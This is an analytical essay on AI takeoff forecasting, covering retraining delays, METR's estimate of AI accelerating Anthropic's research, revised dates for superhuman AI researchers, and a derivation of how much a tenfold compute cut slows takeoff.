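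Researchers were discussing retraining well before the AI Futures Project changed its model. They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips if AI did all AI research but each new generation took months to train. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, treat training time and the compute needed for experiments as two possible bottlenecks, and find that there may be ways around both.

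Davidson then looked at training time separately in the retraining note for Forethought, published in March 2025 and labelled as rough. The note uses two approaches, which give quite different answers.

The simpler approach counts doublings. Davidson's best guess was that, ignoring retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though it could be as few as two times or more than ten. If retraining is a separate step after each software improvement, a company has to halve the time each step takes to double the overall pace. It can halve training time by using one doubling of software efficiency to train an equally smart model with half the computation, instead of training a smarter one. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, which accounts for the 20% delay.

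In an aggressive scenario, one doubling of software would double the pace. Retraining raises this to two doublings, so the acceleration takes twice as long. Retraining never stops the acceleration in this analysis.

The equation for g gives the same numbers. Suppose hardware is constant and software's growth rate, h, doubles with every five doublings of capability. After a while g rises in step with h, so g also doubles with every five doublings of E. Its relative growth rate is then a fifth of E's, or g/5. The earlier derivation showed that this rate is also h − g. So

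g/5 = h − g, which gives g = h/1.2

Under the old formula, g would be about equal to h, so each stretch of capability now takes 20% longer. If h doubles with each doubling of capability, the same steps give g = h/2, and each stretch takes twice as long. These figures leave out a further delay, which arises because the company now needs better software than before to reach a given capability on schedule, and better software is harder to improve.

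Davidson's other approach was a pair of spreadsheet simulations. Both start with an AI that can do all AI research and took 100 days to train, and with software progress already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one spreadsheet, better algorithms take effect immediately. In the other, the company uses half its compute to look for better algorithms and half to keep training its AI, and each training FLOP counts at the efficiency of the algorithms at the time. This is the equation E′ = T × S, which the AI Futures Project adopted more than a year later.

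Total effective compute grows slowly at first. After 60 days, each new FLOP is worth four of the original ones, but the total has grown by only 60%, because two months of training on half the chips adds little to the company's original 100 days of training. The total has grown 2.5-fold after 100 days and 13-fold after 200, and growth becomes explosive after that. The note's text gives 100-fold for 200 days, which doesn't match its table.

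Davidson measured how long each simulation took to reach infinite capability. In reality progress would hit some limit first, so the times are useful mainly for comparison:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
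| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the takeoff about three times as long if the first run took 100 days and a little over twice as long if it took 30. Both increases are far larger than 20%. Davidson says this is because the doubling count assumes companies shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, while the spreadsheets start with fast progress and a slow training run.

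The equation supports this explanation. If software doubles every month and hardware is constant, g settles at a level where the company could redo all its past training in about 44 days. A company that starts with a 100-day run is well short of that level, so it has much more catching up to do than one that starts with a 30-day run. Some of the threefold difference also seems to come from how Davidson divided the compute, since the company without retraining has twice as much left for finding algorithms.

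The right answer for the AI Futures Model depends on how suddenly AI takes over research. In most of its simulations, automation arrives in stages, so g has time to follow h and the delay should be closer to the doubling count. In a run where AI research speeds up tenfold within a few weeks, the spreadsheets give a better estimate.

Both the equation and the doubling count may overestimate takeoff speed, because they let the effective length of training shrink without limit. Real training has steps that have to happen one after another, and adding chips doesn't shorten those. Davidson notes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't split the work across enough chips. Frontier runs had not clearly shortened by early 2025, but this is weak evidence either way, since software progress had not yet sped up enough to make shorter runs attractive.

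### Reinforcement learning and other gains without a restart

A company can improve an existing model by applying more reinforcement learning to it, rather than training a new one from scratch. The earlier computation keeps its value, and the new computation counts at the efficiency of the latest methods, as in E′ = T × S.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to the very high returns from new post-training techniques that teach a finished base model to reason. In the period before GPT-5, AI companies put their limited training compute into those techniques instead of into larger base models. Spending on post-training grew much faster than spending on pretraining, but Epoch AI expected that to last little more than a year, because post-training would soon make up much of the total training budget. At that point, a company can no longer triple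 its post-training spending without roughly tripling the whole budget.

Reinforcement learning makes the continuing run more realistic but lowers throughput somewhat. The model has to generate long attempts at each task before it can learn from them, which uses chips less efficiently, so Denain and Wu assume a lower rate of chip use for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. When a company moves chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, T therefore falls, and progress speeds up only if the new methods are efficient enough to make up for it. Reinforcement learning also can't replace every restart, because some new architectures need a new base model.

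Other improvements need almost no training. Davidson's examples include better prompts, better tools and quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. A company can apply these to its existing model within days. To the extent that forecasters count them as part of S, the new equation wrongly delays their effect, and the old formula was more accurate.

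If half of the tenfold breakthrough, measured in orders of magnitude, needs no training, capability rises about 3.2-fold on the first day and reaches tenfold after about three and a half months instead of nearly five. The early part of that gain matters most in a takeoff, because the company can immediately use the improved AI for research.

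## What the change does to takeoff forecasts, and how they have fared

For its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project compared forecasts with and without the training-run equation, once using Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs and once using Eli Lifland's. In both cases, adding the equation made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

The forecasters made other changes at the same time, some of which had the opposite effect. After seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland raised the parameter for how fast AI's research taste improves with capability from 2.1 to 2.3, which shortens takeoff. Kokotajlo already had it at 3. The forecasters also removed a shortcut that made the simulation run too fast because it treated current progress as the work of humans alone, when AI was already helping. Because of these other changes, the difference between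 the dates published before and after August is a poor measure of the equation's effect.

### Dating the Automated Coder

Takeoff starts from the Automated Coder (AC), so the model needs an estimate of how capable an AC has to be. The December version based this estimate on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, but nobody knows what length an AC would need. The August version adds two alternative measures, the leading company's revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers.

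The forecasters prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 and extend the trend in the remainder. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an AC would need an uplift of about 20. The remainder would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in May 2028.

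The evidence for the starting value was poor. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026, which the forecasters assumed was an exaggeration. If the forecasters had accepted that figure and assumed that the remainder would double every three and a half months, as the employee surveys suggested, they would have forecast the AC for around the start of 2027.

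All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Lifland and colleagues published these forecasts for the AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

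The dates are conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow them down. The AI Futures Project had previously been unclear about this, because its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns while some of the forecasters assumed none. Under the new definition, a forecast of 2028 would not be wrong if governments limited compute in 2027 and the AC then arrived in 2032.

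### Adjustments outside the model

The forecasters adjust the simulation's output by hand for things the model leaves out. Brendan Halstead's takeoff adjustments are the most explicit, and they apply to the time between the AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

Halstead worried that the model leaves out steps in real AI research that must happen one after another. So each simulated takeoff has a 25% chance of getting a minimum length of six months. When the minimum applies, a three-month takeoff becomes a six-month one, and anything already longer than six months stays the same.

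Halstead also thought the model's slow takeoffs were too slow, because AI would speed up chip design and production as well as software. Each simulated takeoff therefore gets a maximum length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A 12-year takeoff, for example, stays at 12 years only a quarter of the time. Halstead wrote that allowing for automated hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely", but half of the simulated takeoffs longer than five years are still longer than five years after the adjustment.

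As in December, Lifland adjusts the forecast toward a faster takeoff for similar reasons, and Kokotajlo also adjusts it toward a faster one. All three therefore expect a faster takeoff than the simulation gives, at least at the slow end of the range. Only Halstead explicitly lengthens the fastest takeoffs.

Halstead thought the simulation was overconfident about the AC itself and lowered its 70% chance of one by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland also moved his AC forecast later, as he had in December. Three months later, the evidence suggested that both should have shifted toward an earlier date instead.

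### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR began examining Anthropic's internal data on 12 August, four days before the update came out, and finished on 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising, a comment the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

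The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, which rose when METR added unreleased models. The index is convenient for testing the takeoff model because, under the AI Futures Project's conversion from effective compute, it rises at a speed proportional to g, the rate of AI progress.

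METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave this little weight, because they had answered informal polls without much thought and because faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same amount.

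Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons METR gave for thinking its estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving faster than elsewhere. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

Outsiders can't do much to settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*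 (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown other companies how to go faster.

### From METR's estimate to a date

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If progress speeds up by a factor of 1.9 and AI causes 80% of the increase, the speedup from AI alone is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.

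Kokotajlo's inputs gave the most aggressive of the August forecasts, and even they implied less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup from AI by November 2026. A speedup that large would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August the forecasters had thought the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the speed of that scenario.

The size of the model's error depends on where the true speedup falls in METR's range. If Anthropic's progress had sped up only 1.3-fold, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected for the year.

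To make new forecasts, the AI Futures Project kept the model and its inputs but discarded the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate. Each simulation draws its own inputs, such as how fast research taste improves or how much an AC needs to be able to do. Out of 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 had AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026. Among the simulations that matched the estimate, the median date for reaching Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027, only three months after the observation.

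In these simulations, AI is already good at research as well as coding. In the median simulation, it has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. It is therefore already close to SAR, and it speeds up its own progress on the way there.

The forecasters then added a second condition, that AI's speedup had been 1.2 in May 2026, which moved the dates later. In most of the simulations that reached 1.7 in November, the speedup had grown faster than it would have by rising from 1.2 in May, so the second condition removed many of the most explosive ones.

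Filtering can only choose among explanations already in the model. If AI is speeding up research in a way the model doesn't include, the filter will still return the simulations that give the right number, possibly for the wrong reason. Filtering also gives too much weight to a noisy measurement if it treats 1.7 as exact. Values near the bottom of METR's range were much more likely under the August forecasts, so a full statistical update would give a value below 1.7 and a later SAR than February 2027.

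The forecasters compared the result with several simpler methods:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's research speedup per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on which research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
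| Extending employees' reports of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson also suggests 2027, if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence because nearly all of them start from Anthropic's recent progress or its employees' reports. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates are too early.

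The forecasters settled on 2027 as the likely year for SAR and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

### What the model got wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered errors in the model's inputs and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AI that is nearly an AC.

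The training-run equation can explain only a small part of the miss. It could have contributed because it makes the model respond more slowly to better algorithms, and real progress accelerated faster than the model predicted. Suppose AI's speedup rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. The equation g′ = g(h − g) shows how high h, the growth rate of T × S, must be to raise g that quickly. If effective compute was growing a little over tenfold per year before AI started to help, h must reach about 2.0 times its old level by November. Under the old formula, it would need to reach only 1.7 times that level. At this pace, g lags h by nearly three months.

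So the equation could account for an error of about three months, while Lifland's median for SAR moved by about three years. The calculation ignores that slower training also delays the AI that helps with research, but this extra delay should be small because AI contributed little for most of the period.

The equation makes METR's estimate harder to explain. Training compute hadn't started growing faster, so software has to account for the whole increase in h. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and software used to improve threefold a year, the growth rate of software must have risen to about 3.1 times its old level, compared with only 2.5 times under the old formula. Anyone who accepts both the equation and a 1.7-fold speedup has to believe that AI is helping research even more than they would infer from the 1.7-fold figure alone.

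A direct test of the equation would need separate figures for training throughput and software efficiency at Anthropic. METR saw data on both, but the data aren't public. The assumption of one continuing run has some support. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A company that finishes a run every month or two can put new algorithms to use quickly, but three runs of unknown size are weak evidence.

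The larger error is probably in how the model converts AI's help into progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research's Greenblatt guesses that overall progress doubles when AI makes research labor about five times as fast. As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Model requires labor to be about eight times as fast. Both figures are well above two because faster workers still have to wait for experiments. If five is closer, the model underestimates how much a given amount of help speeds up progress.

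The model may also have assumed too little help from AI at the start. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made coding twice as fast, but a doubling of coding speed could not by itself produce a 1.7-fold speedup. Either the employees who reported much larger gains were closer to the truth, or AI was also contributing research taste. The filtered simulations favor the second explanation. There was a hint of this in August, when Halstead noted preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead added that the forecasters weren't using taste as an indicator of how soon the AC would arrive.

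Anthropic's employees told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, which only partly fits this explanation. An AI with the taste of a median researcher could still be a very useful assistant, but people whose taste is several times better would continue to make the most important decisions.

Some of the forecast error may have causes other than AI's help. The model's data on compute and other inputs dated from December 2025, and Halstead had heard rumors of a backlog of easy gains in pretraining that could push progress in 2026 above the trend. If the rumors were true, METR may have credited AI with some progress that would have happened anyway. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) acknowledges that only some of the model's input values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

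### Doubts about a 2027 takeoff

Ramez Naam, a futurist and writer, thinks forecasters are relying on the wrong evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares task-length forecasts with data on how employees use AI inside OpenAI and Google. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and AI can reliably complete only much shorter pieces of it. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

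This objection is stronger against the December model, which relied on task length, than against the August one, which gives the most weight to coding uplift. It also applies to METR's new estimate, because the index consists of benchmarks. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on checkable tasks while their usefulness in research grows more slowly. Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so the comparison doesn't show whether this is happening there.

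A reader of the August update raised a related problem with uplift. No matter how much AI speeds up human programmers, that doesn't show it could do the job without them. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task better than people, and uses the current level and growth of uplift to estimate when. If a few tasks are much harder to automate than the rest, uplift could keep rising for a long time before companies stop needing programmers.

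Naam also doubts that the feedback loop is strong enough for an intelligence explosion, arguing in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds much less ability to solve harder ones. The gains in experiments with groups of agents are far below those that explosion models assume. If finding research ideas is one of the harder problems, a million automated researchers would help a company much less than their number suggests.

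Noah Smith, who republished the essay, wasn't sure how much this matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily. He added that many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is one case of parallel agents solving an extremely hard problem, but it doesn't show how much a smaller group using the same model could have done.

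Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks some people have taken it too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not by much, and objects to treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the dates a lot, and the data on past progress is noisy. He also thinks the forecasters should have moved their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing about their own progress. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

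## How much a tenfold compute cut slows takeoff

The slowdown factor, N, is how many times longer the same gain in capability takes after a tenfold compute cut. N compares two takeoffs that start from the same milestone, so many of the errors in the dates cancel out. A forecaster can therefore estimate N well even when their date for the start of takeoff is wrong by years.

### Two wrong answers from the old formula

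The old formula, E = C × S, gets a compute cut wrong whether the forecaster divides cumulative training compute (C) by ten or only slows its growth. Dividing C by ten sets the company's best model back about a year at the recent rate of progress, even though the cut doesn't remove any capability the company already has. If software then keeps improving threefold a year with no new training compute, the formula implies that the company needs about two years to return to its earlier level.

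If C instead grows at a tenth of its former speed, the slowdown is too small. On recent trends, compute contributes about 1.28 a year to g, the rate of AI progress, and software contributes about 1.10, for a total of 2.38. After the cut, compute contributes only 0.13 but software still contributes 1.10, so g falls by only about half, to 1.23.

That result leaves out the loss of nine-tenths of the company's experiments. Correcting for this helps, but the formula still understates the slowdown, because it applies each new algorithm to all past training.

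In the AI Futures Project's newer equation, E′ = T × S, the compute cut divides training throughput (T) by ten but does not immediately change effective compute (E) or software efficiency (S).

### Deriving the slowdown factor

The July 2026 post that introduced the sixfold estimate also derives a formula for N. A reconstruction of that derivation follows, with a check.

The derivation considers two companies that start with identical AI and never get more research compute. The full company keeps all its research compute. The reduced company keeps only 1/k of its research compute (k is 10 for a tenfold cut) and shrinks training, experiments and automated researchers in the same proportion. The derivation compares the two companies at the same capability, which the reduced company reaches later.

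1. The rate of progress is g = T × S / E. At equal E, the reduced company has 1/k of the throughput and, by the definition of N, 1/N of the rate of progress. For the equation to hold, it must have k/N times as much software efficiency as the full company.
2. Software efficiency grows at the rate R / S^β, where R is research effort and β is the fishing-out exponent. The cut divides R by k^α. Here α is the compute elasticity, the percentage change in research effort for a one percent change in experiment compute.
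3. The reduced company's extra software makes the next improvement harder to find, by a factor of (k/N)^β. Its software therefore improves k^α × (k/N)^β times more slowly than the full company's.
4. The reduced company can stay k/N times ahead on software only if its software and its capability slow down by the same factor. So N = k^α × (k/N)^β.

Multiplying both sides by N^β gives N^(1+β) = k^(α+β), and therefore

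N = k^((α+β)/(1+β))

The level of capability does not appear in the result, so the slowdown should be about the same at every stage of takeoff.

This formula holds even without the assumption the post uses to derive it, that software and capability grow at equal rates, which is only roughly true when progress is accelerating. We can take any takeoff by the full company, however explosive, play it N times more slowly, and multiply the software efficiency by k/N throughout. The left side of E′ = T × S then becomes N times smaller. So does the right side, because T is k times smaller and S is k/N times larger. The software equation balances too, because the loss of research effort and the extra difficulty multiply to exactly N.

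So if α is constant and research effort otherwise depends only on how capable the AI is, the reduced company's takeoff follows the same path as the full company's, but N times more slowly. Progress that would have accelerated without the cut therefore still accelerates after it, which is somewhat discouraging.

The extreme cases make sense:

- If β is very large, N approaches k. New software is so hard to find that the company can't make up for any of the missing hardware, and a tenfold cut slows progress tenfold.
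- If β is close to zero, N approaches k^α. The company can find extra software without running into harder problems, so the only lasting damage comes from the lost research effort.
- If α is 1, N equals k whatever the value of β, because research slows in proportion to the cut, just as training does.

The old formula, E = C × S, is also far off when β is near zero. In a takeoff so fast that C hardly changes, it gives N = k^α for every value of β, because under it the reduced company never needs extra software to make up for slower training.

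### A tenfold cut in numbers

Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.8. These values are illustrative, but they give a result close to the median of the simulations. The exponent is 1.4/1.8, or about 0.78, and 10^0.78 is about 6. Other cuts give:

| Size of the cut | Slowdown factor | Software efficiency at the same capability, compared with no cut |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| Fivefold | 3.5 | 1.4 times |
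| Tenfold | 6.0 | 1.7 times |
| Hundredfold | 36 | 2.8 times |

A simple proportional rule slightly overstates how much a twofold compute cut slows progress, and it overstates the effect of a hundredfold cut about threefold. The hundredfold figure is the least reliable, because it assumes that α stays at 0.6 even when experiments become extremely scarce. If research came to depend more heavily on the few experiments left, α would rise and the slowdown would be larger.

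With these values, the old formula would give a slowdown of about fourfold for a tenfold compute cut, even after allowing for the lost experiments. The difference between fourfold and sixfold comes from needing 1.7 times as much software improvement, when each improvement is harder to find than the last.

The same equations can separate the effects of losing training compute and losing experiment compute. If the company lost nine-tenths of its training compute but could still run all its experiments, N would be k^(β/(1+β)), or about 2.8. If it instead lost nine-tenths of its experiment compute and kept all its training compute, N would be k^(α/(1+β)), or about 2.2. The product of the two is about six. In the second case, N is smaller than the fourfold drop in research effort because the company has longer to train with the algorithms it already has, and reaches each level of capability with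 less software.

The sixfold slowdown takes time to appear. On the day of the cut, T falls tenfold while S and E stay the same, so g also falls tenfold. Research effort falls only about fourfold. Software is then improving faster than capability, which pulls g back up, as the logistic equation for g predicts. But as the company gets further ahead on software, the next improvement becomes harder to find, so software progress slows.

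The table below shows the two rates approaching each other. In this example, the full company's hardware stays constant. Its effective compute grows tenfold every year because AI's growing help exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research.

| Time since the cut | Growth of capability | Growth of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times slower | 4.0 times slower |
| 1 year | 7.8 times slower | 4.9 times slower |
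| 2 years | 6.8 times slower | 5.4 times slower |
| 4 years | 6.2 times slower | 5.8 times slower |
| Long run | 6.0 times slower | 6.0 times slower |

The slow start adds about eight months to the reduced company's timeline. It takes six years and eight months to gain the first order of magnitude, compared with one year for the full company. Over three orders of magnitude, those eight months matter much less, and the overall slowdown is a factor of 6.2. The adjustment is faster in a faster takeoff. If the full company gained an order of magnitude every two months, the row for one year would apply after two months.

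### What the simulations found

Real research effort doesn't have a constant elasticity, and it also depends on human and AI labor. So the forecasters added the training-run equation to the full AI Futures Model and tested the formula there. They sampled the model's inputs from their probability distributions and simulated a tenfold cut. N is the time it takes to get from one milestone to another when compute is cut and then frozen, divided by the time it takes when compute is frozen at its existing level.

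The median slowdown was a factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The forecasters also fixed the main inputs at their medians and varied the capability level at which the cut happened. The slowdown stayed between 5.2 and about 6, which is good evidence that it hardly depends on that level, as the formula implies.

For a cut two years before the Automated Coder (AC), the median slowdown fell to about fivefold, because human researchers still do much of the work at that point and a compute cut doesn't remove them. During takeoff, research effort depends almost entirely on experiment compute, so the formula's constant elasticity is a better approximation then than today.

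Most of the spread in the results comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. That rate probably affects N through β. If a given growth in research effort has been producing rapid improvements, ideas must be getting harder to find only slowly, which implies a low β and a smaller slowdown. The other important input is how strongly software progress depends on experiment compute today, which the forecasters estimated by polling AI researchers.

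The formula gives a feel for how much these inputs matter. For a tenfold cut, N is:

| | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.4 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| β = 0.8 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| β = 1.6 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.4 |

The table covers nearly the same range as the 80% interval, although β varies fourfold and α twofold. N is fairly insensitive to β in particular, rising only from six to seven when β doubles from 0.8 to 1.6.

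The interval covers uncertainty about the inputs but leaves out most of the ways the model itself could be wrong. Restarting a training run from scratch would take much longer after a cut, which would make the slowdown larger, but companies could reduce it by shifting their remaining compute to its most productive uses.

The one outside estimate to compare with these figures comes from a commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025), an essay on how much algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. The commenter guessed that with a fifth of the compute, algorithmic progress would be about two times slower with a fixed staff of human researchers. Once AI did all the research, it would be about 3.5 times slower, because the cut would then reduce the number of researchers as well as experiments.

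The formula also gives 3.5 for a fivefold cut, but this match is partly a coincidence because the commenter was estimating the drop in algorithmic progress, while N also includes slower training and the growing difficulty of finding extra software. It is fairer to treat the commenter's guesses as estimates of k^α, which implies an α of about 0.43 with human researchers and 0.78 with automated ones. With β at 0.8, a tenfold cut would then slow takeoff by a factor of 4.8 or 7.5, respectively.

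These results are on either side of six, and as in the simulations, a cut has a smaller proportional effect while people still do most of the research. The commenter's guesses aren't entirely independent, though, because the commenter checked them against survey numbers from the same forecasters' *AI 2027*.

### The comparison with frozen compute

The sixfold figure compares the reduced company with one whose compute has stopped growing, but leading AI companies' compute has been growing quickly. A policy that cuts compute tenfold and then freezes it also ends that growth, and N measures only the effect of the cut.

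On recent trends, freezing compute would by itself lower g from 2.38 to about 1.10, making progress 2.2 times slower. A tenfold cut would multiply that slowdown by six, making progress about 13 times slower than in a company whose compute kept growing. This estimate is probably too low, since growing compute also allows more experiments.

The freeze matters much less in a fast takeoff. If AI made software improve ten times as fast as it does now, software would contribute 11 a year to g, and growing compute would add only another 1.28. A company whose compute kept growing would progress about 12% faster than one whose compute was frozen, plus whatever it gained from extra experiments. N is then a reasonable estimate of the policy's whole effect.

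A limit that lets the reduced company's compute keep growing has a much weaker effect than you would expect from N. Suppose a government lets companies use only a tenth of their former share of chips for research, while their total stock of chips keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. The reduced company regains its pre-cut research compute after about 1.8 years, and its compute stays about 1.8 years behind the path it would have followed without the cut.

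The cut can then delay any milestone by at most 1.8 years. The company had this much compute once before, and it now has better algorithms and a better starting model, so it can't progress more slowly than it would have then. A one-year takeoff would stretch to no more than 2.8 years, compared with an estimated six years if compute were frozen. If total compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the maximum delay would be about 5.7 years, so the result depends heavily on how fast companies can still add chips.

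In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete. The software equation gives a similar long-run result if research effort depends only on compute. Software can improve at a steady rate only if research effort grows as fast as the problems get harder. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of research effort, and so halves the software growth it can sustain.

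The delay therefore keeps getting longer if compute growth is permanently reduced, but eventually levels off if a one-off cut is followed by normal growth. If compute is frozen after the cut, the company keeps being slowed for as long as the freeze lasts. The sixfold estimate describes this last case.

### Why an early cut gains more time

A slowdown factor of six turns one remaining year of takeoff into about six years, and two remaining months into about one year. The cut removes the same share of the company's compute in both cases, but it adds about five years in the first and about ten months in the second.

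The 80% interval adds less uncertainty than the length of takeoff without the cut. If takeoff would take one year on frozen compute, the interval implies 3.5 to 8 years with a tenfold cut. But the December 2025 forecasts gave substantial probability both to takeoffs of less than a year and to takeoffs of more than three.

A later cut delays takeoff less because it only slows the part that remains. If N is six, each month of takeoff that passes before the cut reduces the delay by five months. The AI Futures Project gives 1.5 years as an example of the time from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) at full speed. If we ignore the difference between full-speed and frozen compute, a tenfold cut at AC would stretch this to nine years. If the government waited a year after AC and then made the same cut, the remaining six months would take three years, for a total of four.

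Cutting compute before AC could gain more time than cutting it at AC, although N is a little lower before AC. Suppose AC is two years away and takeoff will last another 1.5 years. TED-AI would be 17.5 years away if a slowdown of five applied to the whole period, and 11 years away if the cut came only at AC. Both figures assume that compute stays frozen for more than a decade, which would be hard for any policy to achieve.

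If the limit is a percentage of a growing stock of chips, starting it early mainly delays AC. The AI Futures Project notes that it also lengthens takeoff, but to a lesser degree. One likely reason is that the companies keep adding chips during the longer wait for AC, so they begin takeoff with more research compute than if the limit had started at AC.

An outside modeler used the same group's software equations to simulate military strikes that removed 90% of the leading company's present and future compute and also damaged the AI supply chain. The delay to superintelligence depended strongly on timing, falling from about 7.5 years for early strikes to six months for strikes close to the date when superintelligence would otherwise have finished training. The supply chain damage makes these numbers hard to compare with a simple tenfold cut, but the pattern is the same.

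The timing of the cut also affects which AI systems people have during the extra years. Suppose takeoff covers four orders of magnitude of effective compute and each takes half as long as the one before. A sixfold slowdown then gives:

| Order of magnitude | Without the cut | With the cut | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 48 months | 40 months |
| Second | 4 months | 24 months | 20 months |
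| Third | 2 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Fourth | 1 month | 6 months | 5 months |

More than half of the extra time comes during the first order of magnitude, when the AI is least capable. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious drawback of limiting compute to a constant percentage. It would rather have the extra time late in the intelligence explosion, when moving too fast is more dangerous and when more capable AI systems could help with alignment and governance.

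This pattern depends on takeoff accelerating. In the December 2025 model, with Lifland's inputs, only 38% of simulations had a "taste-only singularity". In the median case, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, each doubling of AI's research speedup would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste were improving. If progress on frozen compute slowed like this after AI took over all the research, more of the delay from a compute cut would come at the higher levels of capability.

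The fastest takeoffs are also likely to have a somewhat smaller slowdown factor, N. A low β helps progress accelerate, because ideas run out more slowly, and it lets a company with less compute replace more of the missing hardware with software. With α at 0.6, N is about five if β is 0.4 and seven if β is 1.6. A two-month takeoff with the lower β would stretch to about ten months, while a three-year takeoff with the higher β would stretch to 21 years.

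## How far software progress depends on compute

A tenfold compute cut immediately slows training tenfold. Its effect on the search for better algorithms is much less certain, and this accounts for most of the uncertainty about the slowdown factor, N. With a fishing-out exponent β of 0.8, the cut would slow takeoff by a factor of 2.8 if researchers could find better algorithms without any compute (a compute elasticity α of 0), and by a factor of 10 if research slowed in proportion to the cut (an α of 1).

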